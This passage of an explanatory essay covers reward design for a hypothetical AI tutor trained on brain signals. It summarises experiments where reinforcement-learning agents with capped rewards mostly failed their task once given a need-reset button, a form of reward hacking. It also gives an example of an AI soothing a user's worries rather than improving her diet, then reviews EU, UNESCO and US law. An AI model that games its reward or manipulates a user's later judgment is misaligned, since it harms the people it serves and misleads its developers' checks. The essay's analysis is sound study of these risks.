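A developer could also cap the reward so that readings above, say, 0.7 earn nothing extra. This should remove the incentive for extreme stimulation. MindMelody works similarly by aiming for a particular mood. But an agent could still earn the capped reward through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, a paper from November, tested this in two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has to use a key to get to a ball. The agent also has three artificial needs, to see new views, pick things up and open doors, which grow over time and shrink when it does those things. If D is the sum of the squares of the needs, the agent's satisfaction reward at each step is

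D(before) − D(after)

Over a whole episode, these differences add up to D at the start minus D at the end. Each need starts at 0.5, so D starts at 0.75, and no behavior can earn more than 0.75 in satisfaction. Completing the task earns a separate reward of up to 1.

Metoyer then gave the agent a button that instantly reset all its needs to zero. In DoorKey, agents with the button learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, they learned it in none of 20 runs with the button, compared with all 20 without it.

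The reward didn't favor this outcome. With the button present, the best plans Metoyer found press it once or twice and then complete the task, earning at least 1.46 in every layout tested. The trained DoorKey agents typically earned about 0.7. They hadn't really learned to use the button either, since their behavior stayed close to random. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that almost random behavior already collected most of the available satisfaction, masking the rare reward for finishing.

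In the main DoorKey setting, the satisfaction reward helped a lot until the agent could trigger it directly by pressing a button. Agents with only the task reward succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the satisfaction reward raised this to 20, and adding the button lowered it to 1. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, the agents succeeded in 3 of 20 runs, and with a penalty of 0.1 they succeeded in all 20. Metoyer had predicted only 3 successes at the larger penalty.

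The experiment used tiny worlds and a single learning algorithm, so the numbers won't carry over to a tutor. But it shows that a cap can limit how hard a system pursues reward without making it do its job. A tutor whose reward for delight is capped might use a modest amount of confetti and never teach fractions. Penalizing the confetti would help, but only after somebody had identified it as the equivalent of the button. The researcher in Metoyer's worlds already knew about the button, having installed it.

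### Asking again later

A test on Friday, or a conversation with the pupil and a parent a month later, comes closer to measuring what they wanted from the tutor. The delay gives novelty time to wear off, as it did for the relationship-seeking chatbots in the month-long trial.

Delayed judgments are slow and don't show which of many small choices helped, so a developer will be tempted to train on the headband's signal and use the tests only as a check. The developer needs about 63 pupils per tutor for that check to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two tutors, at the usual significance level. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation with the same reliability takes nearly 400 pupils per tutor.

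If the later judgment becomes the reward, the tutor has a reason to influence that judgment too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes Alice, who asks an AI to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An AI trained to maximize her future satisfaction can do this more easily by soothing her worries about her health than by improving her diet. Alice ends up eating badly but sincerely satisfied, so asking her later doesn't reveal the problem. It would help to ask what she wanted at the start, and to check her health as well as her opinion. For the tutor, the equivalent check is a fractions test written by someone else. The tutor could still teach to the test, but a pupil who can answer unfamiliar questions about fractions has learned at least some of what the parents wanted.

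Uesato and colleagues suggest using a tampering detector to decide whether to release a system. Delayed tests could be used the same way. The tutor would then have much less opportunity to learn how to pass them than if they were used as a reward in every lesson. This works only if the developer is willing to cancel a product that pupils say they love.

### What the law restricts

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to restricting the optimization itself. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers systems that have this effect as well as those designed for it. One of the act's recitals, which are explanatory and not binding, mentions that brain-machine interfaces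 and virtual reality could make such manipulation easier.

This ban therefore allows training on a brain signal unless it leads to sufficiently harmful manipulation. A tutor that made a child compulsive might be banned, but one that wasted a pupil's afternoons on confetti probably wouldn't be. The act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons, and this ban could matter more for schools. It would probably cover a classroom headband that scored delight, whatever the developer did with the score, but it would not cover the same headband at home.

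UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers manipulation through neurotechnology and the protection of brain data, and it advises against non-therapeutic use by children, which would rule out the tutor. The recommendation is not binding, so governments would have to turn it into law before it restricted the collection of brain signals or training on them.

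In the United States, the laws written specifically for brain data are state privacy laws. Colorado and California passed theirs in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws mostly add neural data to the sensitive information that companies must handle with special care, for example by getting consent or letting people limit its use. Colorado's law applies only to data used, or meant to be used, to identify someone, which a tutor doesn't need to do. Connecticut's law defines neural data by activity in the central nervous system, so data from a wristband that measures sweat probably wouldn't count.

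These state laws cover the use of data as well as its collection, so they apply when a company trains an AI on a recording. But they regulate permission, not the goal of the training. Once a parent has validly agreed to let a company train its tutor on a child's readings, the laws don't stop the company from training the tutor to push those readings as high as possible.
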